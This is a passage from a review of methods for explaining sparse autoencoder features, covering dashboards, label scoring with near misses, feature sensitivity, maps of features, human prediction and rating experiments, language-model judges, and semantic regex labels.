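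Showing weaker activations alongside the strongest helps readers, but they also need to know how common each strength is. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, suggests that Anthropic's feature browser, which groups contexts by activation strength, should print each group's share of all activations. If a page shows five contexts from a top group with 0.4% of the activations and five from a bottom group with 90%, the groups look equally important, although the bottom one is 225 times as large. The post's example is a "code error" feature that also activates on many other things. Using it to detect code errors would produce many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss real errors.

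Even with a fixed rule for choosing contexts, the random draw of contexts can affect a label's score far more than the label's wording. Van der Ben and colleagues measure reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features, so 1 is perfect. For simulation on the smaller of their two models, reliability was 0.86 when only the label's wording changed, but about zero when the random draw changed. The labels stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing labels would not reveal the problem.

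The source of the texts matters too. For detection on the larger model, it accounted for 50% of the variance, compared with 11% for SAE design. Some of this is legitimate, since a feature that responds to programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections of text, and the ten features with the best simulation scores on each overlapped less than chance would predict. The source also determined which features had anything to display. In the smaller model, 258 features had at least one activating context in the Pile sample, but only 215 did in the Wikipedia sample. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring features on several random draws and being cautious if reliability is below 0.5.

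### Near misses and labels that are too broad

Even a better sample of activating contexts contains no texts on which the feature is inactive. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) add such texts by searching for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. A label then has to separate two groups of similar sentences, which is much harder than telling activating sentences from random ones.

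EleutherAI's "stop" feature activates on the word "stop" only when "don't" or "won't" comes before it. In a test with equal numbers of activating sentences and near misses like "The bus stop is closed", the label "the word stop" classifies only half the sentences correctly. Ma and colleagues found that automatic labels tend to be too broad in this way and to ignore a feature's unrelated second or third trigger. Their remedy is a label with separate components, which a language model revises over several rounds.

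Another way to get near misses is to have a language model write them. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a label and writes some texts that should activate the feature and some similar ones that should not. Act is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and Bnd is the share of the second group that leaves it inactive. The score is

2 × Act × Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

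Because the model writes the texts from the label, the two kinds of error lower different parts of the score. For the label "the word stop", the model might write "The bus stop is closed" as a text that should activate the feature. Act falls because the feature doesn't activate. For the narrower label "stop after don't", the model might write "He won't stop" as a near miss. Bnd falls because the feature does activate. A low value on either part reduces the score more than it would reduce a simple average. With Act at 0.4 and Bnd at 1, the score is 0.57, while a simple average would be 0.7.

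On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, labels based on Neuronpedia's contexts scored 82.1% at first and 91.4% after an automated agent revised them using the results of such tests. So the stored contexts were a decent starting point, but near misses contained information that the contexts lacked. The agent can also look for triggers without stored contexts, by putting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short frame such as "The ___". Labels that started from this search scored lower (72.7% at first and 88.5% after revision), but the search sometimes found activating tokens that were missing from the stored contexts.

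Near misses are especially important for ambitious labels, such as "reasoning". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, studied features that appear to represent reasoning because they respond more to texts that contain it. Such texts also contain typical words and phrases, and a dashboard of reasoning texts would look the same if a feature responded only to those. The researchers therefore inserted tokens into texts to see whether the tokens alone would activate the feature, and had a language model search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports counterexamples in which versions of strongly activating reasoning texts suppressed the feature. It concludes that SAEs can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning.

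### Whether a feature activates on texts like its examples

Most of the near misses above differ from the example contexts in a way that a better label could state. But some features have near misses that people can't tell apart from the examples. To measure how common this is, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature activates on texts similar to its example contexts.

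For each feature, the researchers collected 15 contexts from a sample of 2 million tokens. Ten had the strongest activations, and five were drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each context included the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini was given the 15 contexts and generated ten similar texts. The sensitivity score is the share of those ten that activated the feature. The prompt did not include the feature's label. In early trials, adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

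Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 contexts and still activated on at least 90% of them after the contexts were shortened. Most of these scored well. But of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, which a reader would have most reason to trust, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity and label scores were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

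With only ten texts per feature, a feature that activates on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time by chance, so some of the 82 are probably more reliable than they look. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23. But the filtering may have made features look more predictable overall, because it removed rare features and those that need a long context, which could well be less predictable.

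A low score might also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with the example contexts of features with high label scores, without knowing which texts were which. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Although this was a check on the materials and not a test of comprehension, the annotators had much the same evidence as someone reading a dashboard. They would presumably have wrongly predicted that most of the 62 texts would activate the feature.

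One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Training an SAE favours using as few features as possible, so if one feature represents mathematics and another represents algebra, the mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra. The contexts shown for it would all be about mathematics, and a reader would have to notice that algebra was missing. Absorption may become more common as SAEs grow, and average sensitivity fell with size in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested.

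### Triggers and effects

A feature can push a model's output towards a different subject from the one that activates it. Most labels describe only what activates the feature, so it's natural to assume that the two subjects match. Liu and colleagues compared triggers and effects for 215 features where they could describe both well. To find the effects, they changed each feature's activation, by default at the token where it was strongest, and recorded which next tokens became more likely. For 70.7% of these features, the triggers and the promoted tokens differed in meaning.

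| What activates the feature | Some tokens it promotes | Relation | Share of features with this relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | mortar, limestone, blocks | Same concept | 29.3% |
| Tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia | Different but related | 63.7% |
| Legal citations | Code, amended, statutes | Different but related | 63.7% |
| "Progress" and related forms | whilst, enquiry | No known connection | 7.0% |

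The 70.7% probably overstates the problem for readers. A language model helped classify the pairs, and the boundary between "same" and "related" is blurry. Someone who knows that a feature responds to legal citations could easily guess that it promotes "statutes". But the related group also contains a feature that activates on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", which few people would guess. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues found that a score based on the effects of changing a feature could explain features that trigger-based methods missed.

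Dashboards do show some of a feature's effects, in their lists of positive and negative logits. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose testing whether such a list is meaningful by checking whether the top ten tokens have similar spellings, whether the model represents them similarly, and whether the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in two sizes of Gemma 2 pass all three checks. That share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples, and the spelling check may exclude lists like "Malibu, Kauai, Puglia" that make sense to people. Still, readers would do better to ignore the lists for many features.

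They also compare the encoder's weights with the model's representation of each input token to list the tokens that a feature detects. In Llama 3.1 8B, these lists are often coherent in the early layers but almost never after the first third of the model. Almost none of the output lists are coherent at the start, but more than half are in the last layer. A dashboard that shows only output lists is therefore least useful for this model's early features.

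Some features mainly affect attention, an effect that neither example contexts nor lists of promoted tokens can show. These features change which earlier tokens the next layer draws on, or make their own token more likely to be drawn on later. When Liu and Deng removed such features, the typical effect on attention was at least nine times as large as for comparable features, and often much larger.

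A single list also implies that the feature has the same effect everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing a feature in up to 64 contexts. For each context c, they computed

Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

They scaled each Δ to length 1 and averaged the dot products of all pairs. An average of 1 means that removing the feature always changes the scores of the same tokens in the same proportions. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text. Removing it lowers the score for "apple" when the word is "apple" and the score for "car" when the word is "car". If no other scores change, the dot product of these two Δs is 0, even though the feature did the same job both times.

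Hoang and colleagues found that consistent effects were very rare in three SAE designs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Among features involved in tasks such as copying or following a rule in the prompt, the effects had a single consistent direction in 3 of 239 cases. Among features tied to the country a city is in, the same was true of 25 of the 10,632 with enough data. Another 14% to 36% of the country features, depending on the SAE design, had effects with some simpler structure, usually involving several directions. In both groups, more than half of the cases fitted none of the patterns the method can identify, so their effects remain largely undescribed.

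The features can still matter to the model's performance. In one SAE, removing nine of the task features together reduced the model's accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict Liu and Deng's finding that a quarter of features have coherent output lists, because the two groups measured different things. When Liu and Deng removed a feature to check its list, they looked at one token's score on one text, while Hoang and colleagues compared scores for the whole vocabulary across many texts. A feature could promote "freezer" in every text and still have varying effects on other tokens. A display could show this variation by presenting the effects separately for each example context, as Bricken and colleagues did when they underlined the tokens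 whose predictions changed.

### Maps of many features

A map of thousands of features has room for little more than a point and a label for each, so readers judge similarity by distance. A feature's direction has thousands of entries, and showing it in two dimensions can distort these distances, even with only four features. Four equally dissimilar features fit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, but no flat arrangement keeps all the distances equal. On a square, opposite corners are about 1.4 times as far apart as adjacent ones, so two of the six pairs would look less similar than the others.

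The usual method, UMAP, finds each feature's nearest neighbours in the original space, then positions the features to keep neighbours close together on the map. This isn't always possible. If a feature is similar to two distant groups, UMAP can place it with one group, away from similar features in the other, or between the two, where it may end up next to unrelated features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, in which UMAP distorts the distance between two features about music albums that are nearest neighbours in the original space.

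Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, therefore puts a second view beside the UMAP map. This view uses ball mapper, a method from topology, the study of how shapes are connected. Ball mapper picks some features as centres and draws a ball of a fixed radius around each, so that every feature is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node in a graph, and two nodes are linked if they share a feature. One node in the Gemma graph contains sugar, honey and bee, which places it on the border between food and animals. If another node contained bee and wasp, the two would be linked, and a reader could open them to see that they share "bee".

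A link in this graph always reflects closeness in the original space, but nearness on a UMAP map may not. Readers can also draw different conclusions from the two views. In the middle layers of Gemma, UMAP showed two large clusters of everyday concepts, while ball mapper showed many smaller ones. But the graph depends on the radius of the balls, since large balls merge different groups and small ones split groups up. Unrelated nodes can also end up side by side when the program draws the graph on a flat screen. In both views, a feature appears only if its label is similar enough to a word on a chosen list, so a feature with a bad label may be missing or in the wrong category.

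*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) focuses on crowding. Its tool, Concept Explorer, first shows a small set of landmark features, and readers can open the region around a landmark to see more. The program chooses landmarks by moving at random between neighbouring features many times and keeping the ones it visits most. Repeating this produces progressively coarser levels, each drawn with UMAP. In a map of 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, one landmark opened into 20 features, with programming symbols, placeholders and list separators in different areas. Showing fewer points at a time reduces overlap, but UMAP can still distort each level.

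Concept Explorer positions features by their labels, not their directions, so two features are close if their labels have similar meanings. GPT-5 mini wrote each label from the 16 strongest contexts, and any mistakes in the labels carry over to the map. Even an accurate label can be hard to place. The label for feature 11714 mentions file extensions and command-line keywords, but also the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The feature is in a group called "Programming, glyphs, and emojis", where readers wouldn't expect to find "nasal". The tool also suggests looking for rare concepts among isolated points, but a point may be isolated only because its label has unusual wording.

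No one has tested either tool with readers. Yan and colleagues describe several worked examples, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler describe one use case, but the developers did the exploring in both papers. It is unknown whether other people would find related features more reliably with these tools than with an ordinary UMAP map.

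## Experiments in which people predict or rate a feature from examples

Researchers can test whether people understand a feature by showing them examples and asking them to predict what the feature does on new input. Most such experiments use image models. Participants in these learn a lot from examples alone, although they sometimes get the right answer for the wrong reason. Experiments with language models are fewer and smaller, and many collect ratings instead of predictions.

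### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of showing people what a unit in an image model responds to. The first uses synthetic images, which a program creates by adjusting an image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. The second uses ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit, much like the example contexts on a dashboard.

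On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, with two new photographs between them. One of the new photographs also activated the unit strongly, and participants had to pick it and say how confident they were. They then learned whether they were right.

In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 92% with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without examples, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The advantage of photographs therefore seems reliable, but the accuracy for synthetic images is uncertain.

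The second experiment also varied how much participants saw. With only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 64% for synthetic images. Showing nine images instead of one tended to help, and so did adding images that barely activate the unit. Three participants said these barely activating images were important to their decisions. Standard dashboards for language-model features don't include such examples. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 23.

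These accuracies are close to the best people could achieve, because Borowski and colleagues selected new photographs from the two extremes of each unit's activation range. Choosing between a photograph that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it moderately would be harder.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Suppose a unit responds to fish scales. The photographs that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least might show dogs. If the two new photographs show a fish and a dog, participants can choose the fish without noticing the scales.

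Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, identified this problem while comparing neurons with directions from a learned dictionary. A dictionary is a set of directions that a program finds in a layer's activity. Training an SAE is one way to get one, but Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activity by adding a few directions together without subtracting any. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activity on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This paired each neuron with a direction for one of the main patterns in its own top images.

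The researchers recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the experiments successfully, which included passing attention checks. The paper reports a total of 16,835 responses, which is 35 for each of the 481, so the total probably includes responses that were not analysed. The task was nearly the same as in the earlier study, but each participant saw either neurons or dictionary directions. In the second and third experiments, they tried to remove the shortcut by choosing inactive examples from the same categories as the active ones, or from related categories.

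| Experiment | Image model | Inactive examples | Accuracy for neurons | Accuracy for dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2 | ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3 | VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary directions every time. If they had mainly relied on categories, matching the categories should have lowered accuracy in both columns, but accuracy for dictionary directions didn't fall. But Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the matching had only partly worked, so some of the 85.1% may still come from recognising categories.

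The choice between neurons and directions also affected which model looked easier to understand. ResNet50 was 3.6 percentage points ahead of VGG16 for directions, but the two models did not differ significantly for neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition, which seems to be more common in ResNet50 and makes its individual neurons harder to read.

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) use a newer protocol in which people predict where a feature will activate. The 228 participants studied SAE features from six image models. For each feature, they saw a synthetic image, photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of the important areas. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average heat scores 50%,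 and hotter spots score more. Average scores for the six models ranged from 71% to 86%.

These percentages can't be compared with the accuracies in the table because they aren't shares of correct answers. The task also requires the feature to be somewhere in the new photograph. Someone could click in the right place every time and still lack the ability to tell when the feature is absent, which is half of what comprehension means here.

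### What carries over to text

The image studies make it plausible that people can learn what a text feature does from examples, without a label or expertise. They also give a reason to add inactive examples to dashboards. It is less clear how accurate people would be with text, because most people can take in nine photographs at a glance but have to read nine text snippets one at a time. The important part of a snippet may also be a single word whose effect depends on a much earlier word.

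Inactive examples need to be chosen more carefully when they are text. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the snippets that activate it least are a random sample of everything else. The topic stands out when ten recipes appear next to a random sample, and participants could do well by picking whichever new text is about food, the same shortcut as with the fish and the dog. To match categories, the inactive examples would have to be near misses, such as recipes in which the cup feature stays inactive.

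The clicking task could be adapted to text by having people mark the token where they expect the feature to activate. This would reveal some mistakes that a choice between two whole texts hides. For example, a reader who thinks the cup feature is about cooking might choose the text that activates it but mark the wrong token, such as "rice" or "stir".

### Finding the text that doesn't belong

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* reports the most direct test of people's predictions for SAE features in language models. In it, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if nobody can put the difference into words. They leave out labels because a clear feature can get a bad label, so researchers can't tell from a low label score whether the feature or the labelling method is at fault.

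In the first test, intruder detection, the participant sees five snippets of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the participant has to find the one that doesn't. This intruder comes from texts that activate other features. The activating tokens are marked in the four snippets, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder so that participants can't identify it by the number of marks. All four activating snippets come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, which makes it possible to compare strong and weak activations.

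The second test, example embedding scoring, needs neither people nor a large language model. A small model turns each snippet into a list of numbers, so that a program can calculate how similar two snippets are. For a new snippet q, the program computes

lean(q) = average similarity to activating snippets − average similarity to non-activating snippets

The score is the probability that a new activating snippet has a higher lean than a new non-activating one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The test takes little enough compute to run on many features, but it worked well only after the researchers had trained the small model on similar tasks.

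The authors took the intruder test themselves. They judged 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, mostly with 10 to 20 sets of snippets per feature. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average and 78% of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

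The average is more reliable than the scores for single features. Someone whose true accuracy on a feature is 64% could easily score anywhere from 40% to 88% on a test with 15 sets. The average comes from two experts who had designed the test, and there is no comparable figure for people new to the field.

The test is also fairly easy, because the intruder activates some other feature and will usually be about something else. The marks could help too, since marks on random tokens may look out of place whatever the text is about. An expert who finds the intruder may therefore have only a rough idea of the feature's topic. Failures are more informative, because if an expert can't find an unrelated snippet among four that activate the feature, the examples almost certainly don't convey what the feature does.

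### Ratings of features and neurons

In a rating study, people look at a feature's page and say how clear the feature seems. Bricken and colleagues used this method in 2023 to compare SAE features with neurons. However, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues point out that a single author rated all 162 features and neurons.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used more raters and a scale from 0 to 100. Their features and neurons came from Pythia-70M, another very small language model. The page for each one started with the tokens that activated it most strongly, followed by the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it. Example contexts came next, with darker blue for stronger activation. Raters then described the feature or neuron and rated how interpretable it was and how complex its meaning was.

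| How the researchers chose them | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on matching verbs to subjects | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on a classifier of professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features got higher ratings than neurons in every row. This agrees with the image experiments, in which people predicted dictionary directions better than neurons. The highest-rated features were probably also easy ones. Marks and colleagues show that many of the features behind the profession classifier detect gendered pronouns or names, which raters would recognise immediately.

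Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but they recruited them from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They say this choice certainly influenced the results, and they expect ratings from the general public to vary more. The averages could be higher or lower, because newcomers might struggle with the lists of tokens but might also be quicker to accept a vague pattern.

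### Which inputs raters see

A rating also depends on the examples raters see. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations are all about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones are about international conflict more generally. Another feature's strongest activations are about the Space Shuttle, but it also activates weakly on "enterprise" in a text about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. Raters who saw only the strongest examples would rate "nuclear weapons" and "Space Shuttle" as excellent labels.

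Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that most rating studies of image neurons measure only recall, the share of a neuron's activating images that a label covers. Raters in these studies see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether a label fits them. A broad label such as "animal" can get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to lizards, because every lizard is an animal and raters never see the cats and horses on which the neuron is inactive.

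Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of whatever the label describes, across all images:

ρ = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here a is the activation for an image, c is 1 if the image fits the label and 0 if it doesn't, and σ_a and σ_c are the standard deviations of a and c. Every cat image would now lower the score of the label "animal". But people have to supply c, and paying three people to check every image would cost about $600 per label.

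Checking a random sample is cheaper but doesn't work well for rare things. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 images contain a lizard. A random sample of 90 images will usually contain none, and then there is nothing to correlate. Importance sampling solves this by making the useful images more likely to be drawn, then giving them less weight in the calculation. If each lizard image is 100 times as likely to be drawn as before, the sample will contain about 45 of them, and each counts for a hundredth as much. In general, for any quantity h,

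average of h under p = average of (p/q) × h under q

where p is the original probability of drawing an image and q is the new one. The best choice is to draw images in proportion to how much they contribute to the correlation. This depends on c, which is unknown until people have checked the images, so Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to make a rough guess. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it towards the guess, because the weights correct for it. With this method, they needed about 30 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

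The other problem was that raters made mistakes, about 13% of the time in a small trial. These mistakes matter a lot when few images fit the label. If 1% of images contain a lizard, a rater who sees 1,000 images will correctly mark about 9 and wrongly mark about 129, so only 6% of the marks will be right. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers with SigLIP's estimate of how likely the image was to fit the label. This reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

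Together, the two methods reduced the cost by a factor of about 150. The full study covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image, for $720. The same accuracy would have cost $108,000 with random sampling and simpler ways of combining the answers. Checking every image for all 1,000 pairs would have cost about $600,000.

Importance sampling should be even more useful for text features than for image features. Neuronpedia's dashboard feature is active so rarely that a random sample of a hundred short snippets would probably include none that activate it. Researchers could instead choose snippets by the feature's activation. This worked for images, though adding SigLIP's guesses worked better. They would still need to include near misses to catch labels that are too broad.

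The cost is low partly because a model's judgement replaces human judgement. SigLIP's estimates affect the final scores, and the top-ranked labelling method also used SigLIP to produce its labels. That method still ranked first when the researchers left SigLIP out of the combination step, but the order of the methods below it changed for one of the two image models. Even the top-ranked method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations, although rater mistakes probably lowered this figure.

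This study measures how accurate a neuron's label is, which limits what a reader could learn from the label. It doesn't measure whether the raters understood the neurons, because they only marked images that contained, for example, a lizard, and didn't need to know that a neuron was involved.

### Ratings and understanding

Two results suggest that people can predict a unit's behaviour fairly well without feeling that they understand it, which makes ratings a poor guide to comprehension. Borowski and colleagues had participants rate how intuitive some of the synthetic images were. The ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral, but in the main task the same kind of image helped people choose correctly 72% to 82% of the time. Several participants also said that their gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought.

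The opposite error is more worrying for anyone who relies on dashboards. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by its topic and overlooked grammar, writing, for example, "text about politics" when the feature responded to plural nouns. A rater who makes this mistake has found a pattern and may well give the feature a high rating, which then reflects confidence in a wrong description. Marks and colleagues don't report how often the ratings failed to match the accuracy of the descriptions, but they collected both ratings and descriptions, so they could have checked the descriptions by running new texts through the model.

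Another experiment in the same paper gives some evidence that people's judgements of features can be good enough to act on. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier mostly learned gender. A person then looked at the features that influenced it most and marked those that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the researchers removed them. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. For the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

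This is stronger evidence than a rating, because removing the wrong features would not have produced this improvement. But the person only had to decide whether each feature was about gender or about work. Someone who thought a feature responded to women's names, when it responded only to "she" and "her", would have made the same correct decision. Similarly, the cooking label for the cup feature might be good enough for removing everything related to food but useless for knowing when the feature activates.

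### Language models in place of human judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge and check it against a small human sample. In the intruder test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked features much as the authors did, with a correlation of 0.83. In a smaller set of 40 features, the two authors' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's had correlations of 0.86 with one author's and 0.69 with the other's. The choice of model mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52. (A separate table in the paper gives 0.75 for a language model it doesn't name. This is probably Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.76 elsewhere.)

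Across 105 features, people's intruder scores correlated at 0.78 with example embedding scores and 0.77 with fuzzing scores, but only 0.48 with detection scores. A feature with a good detection score may therefore still be hard for people to recognise from examples.

Liu and colleagues compared their automatic score for descriptions of features' effects with ratings from two interpretability researchers, who didn't see the score or each other's answers. The researchers rated the plausibility of 40 descriptions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.865. With all ratings reduced to pass or fail, the automatic score agreed with one researcher on 38 descriptions and with the other on 37. The two researchers agreed less often, 70% of the time, about how a feature's triggers were related to its effects, so even specialists find it hard to distinguish "same concept" from "different but related".

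Some studies use language models as raters instead of people. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rate the coherence of 25 features from each of several SAE designs on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.59 for a standard SAE and 2.83 for the most compressed design. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.74.

| Study | What the judges did | Human judges | Agreement between people | Agreement with a language model or automatic score |
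|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | Found the intruder | The two authors | 0.87 | 0.83 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.52 with Llama 3.1 8B |
| Liu and colleagues | Rated descriptions of effects | Two researchers | 0.865 | 37 or 38 of 40 pass-or-fail decisions |
| Mendoza-Smith | Rated coherence | None | None | 0.74 between two language models |

These figures support using language models to compare averages over many features, such as the average scores of two SAE designs. They give less support for trusting a model's score for a single feature, and they don't establish that the judges are right. Two judges who see the same ten recipes will probably agree, wrongly, that the cup feature is about cooking. The annotators in Tian and colleagues' study had this problem when they couldn't tell texts that failed to activate a feature from its real examples.

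The human judges in these comparisons were also specialists, so the results are weak evidence on whether a language model can replace a newcomer as a judge. In the intruder test, the authors usually found features easier to interpret than Claude did. They welcomed this as a sign that the model wasn't relying on patterns too subtle for people to see. But the authors may have learned about each feature as they saw more sets of its snippets, while the model started fresh each time. Today's models are also much more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.5 and may well notice patterns that people miss. Their scores would then overstate how well people understand a feature.

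## Experiments on the wording and grouping of explanations

People may misjudge a feature because the explanation is poor or because the feature is hard to explain in any form. Researchers can tell which is true by giving people different explanations of the same thing. One experiment compared labels for language-model features written in ordinary English with labels in a stricter notation. Another used a much simpler model and compared a plain list of examples with examples grouped by the phrases they share, somewhat like a merged view.

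### A pattern language for labels

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to remove ambiguity from feature descriptions by using a small pattern language. The label "cooking measurements", for example, leaves it unclear whether a tablespoon of butter or a cup of gravel counts. They looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added a component when it captured a recurring pattern, covered more features and kept the language easy to understand. They stopped when they could describe every feature they had examined.

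The name comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to search for exact patterns of characters. A semantic regex can also match by meaning, so a person or a language model has to judge whether a text fits. These are the components, each with text that it matches:

```
Symbol       [:symbol color:]                        a splash of color
Lexeme       [:lexeme color:]                        a coloring book
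Field        [:field color:]                         blue jeans
Context      @{:context politics:}([:field color:])  a blue state
Sequence     [:lexeme color:][:field color:]         colored yellow
Alternation  [:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]            and, or
Optional     [:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]

a red rose, a daisy
```

A symbol matches an exact string. A lexeme matches a word in all its forms, including plurals and tenses, and a field matches anything in a category. A context limits a pattern to one subject, so the political pattern above doesn't match "blue skies". Components written side by side must appear side by side in the text. A vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes the component before it optional, so "a daisy" matches without a color.

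In its explanation of contexts, the paper uses `[:symbol color:]` in a pattern that is supposed to match "Green Party". But by the paper's own definitions, that pattern would match only the word "color" in a political text.

The notation can be very exact when used correctly. EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" would become `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`, which is neither too broad nor too narrow. The cup feature would become `[:field amount:][:symbol cup:]`, and a reader could see immediately that it covers cups of gravel but not tablespoons.

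But a label in exact notation can still be wrong. Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write each semantic regex from a feature's ten strongest contexts. They told it to add a context if all the examples share a topic that the rest of the pattern doesn't cover. Given ten recipes, it would probably write `@{:context cooking:}([:field amount:][:symbol cup:])`. A reader would then rule out the gravel more confidently than before.

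Some features also have no exact semantic regex. The language has no component for "not", so it can't express a rule such as "any Canadian city except Montreal", and Friedman and colleagues' estimates suggest that such rules are common. It also has no component for a gap of arbitrary length, which a pair like "If … then" needs. And a sequence doesn't show which of its tokens activates the feature. One worked example in the instructions is about "the" in phrases like "three times the rate". The answer given is a pattern for a number, "times the" and an amount, which doesn't mark "the" as the important word.

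### Length, repeatability and accuracy

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with English labels from two common methods. In this comparison, the original OpenAI method used five contexts per feature and EleutherAI's used twenty. GPT-4o mini wrote all the labels. They tested 100 features per layer from one SAE family for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B.

| Labels | Median length in characters (all features) | Middle half of lengths | Detection (GPT-2) | Clarity (GPT-2) |
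|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 | 19 to 59 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| English, EleutherAI method | 139 | 119 to 166 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| English, OpenAI method | 55 | 46 to 66 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

One feature activates on the number 54. Its English label includes the phrase "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events", while its semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`. Eleven of those 13 characters are notation, so someone who knows the notation has even less to take in than the character count suggests. However, the semantic regexes are only 14 characters shorter than labels from the OpenAI method. Much of their advantage over the EleutherAI labels comes from the wordiness of those labels, and asking for shorter English might remove much of it.

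When the researchers ran the labelling again on the same features, they got an identical semantic regex 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. Exact repetition is a harsh test for English, because two differently worded sentences can mean the same thing. It is still useful, because features that do the same job are more likely to get the same semantic regex, and a program can then match them. But the semantic regex changed about two times in three, and even a small change can matter to a reader. For example, changing `[:symbol run:]` to `[:lexeme run:]` makes the pattern include "running".

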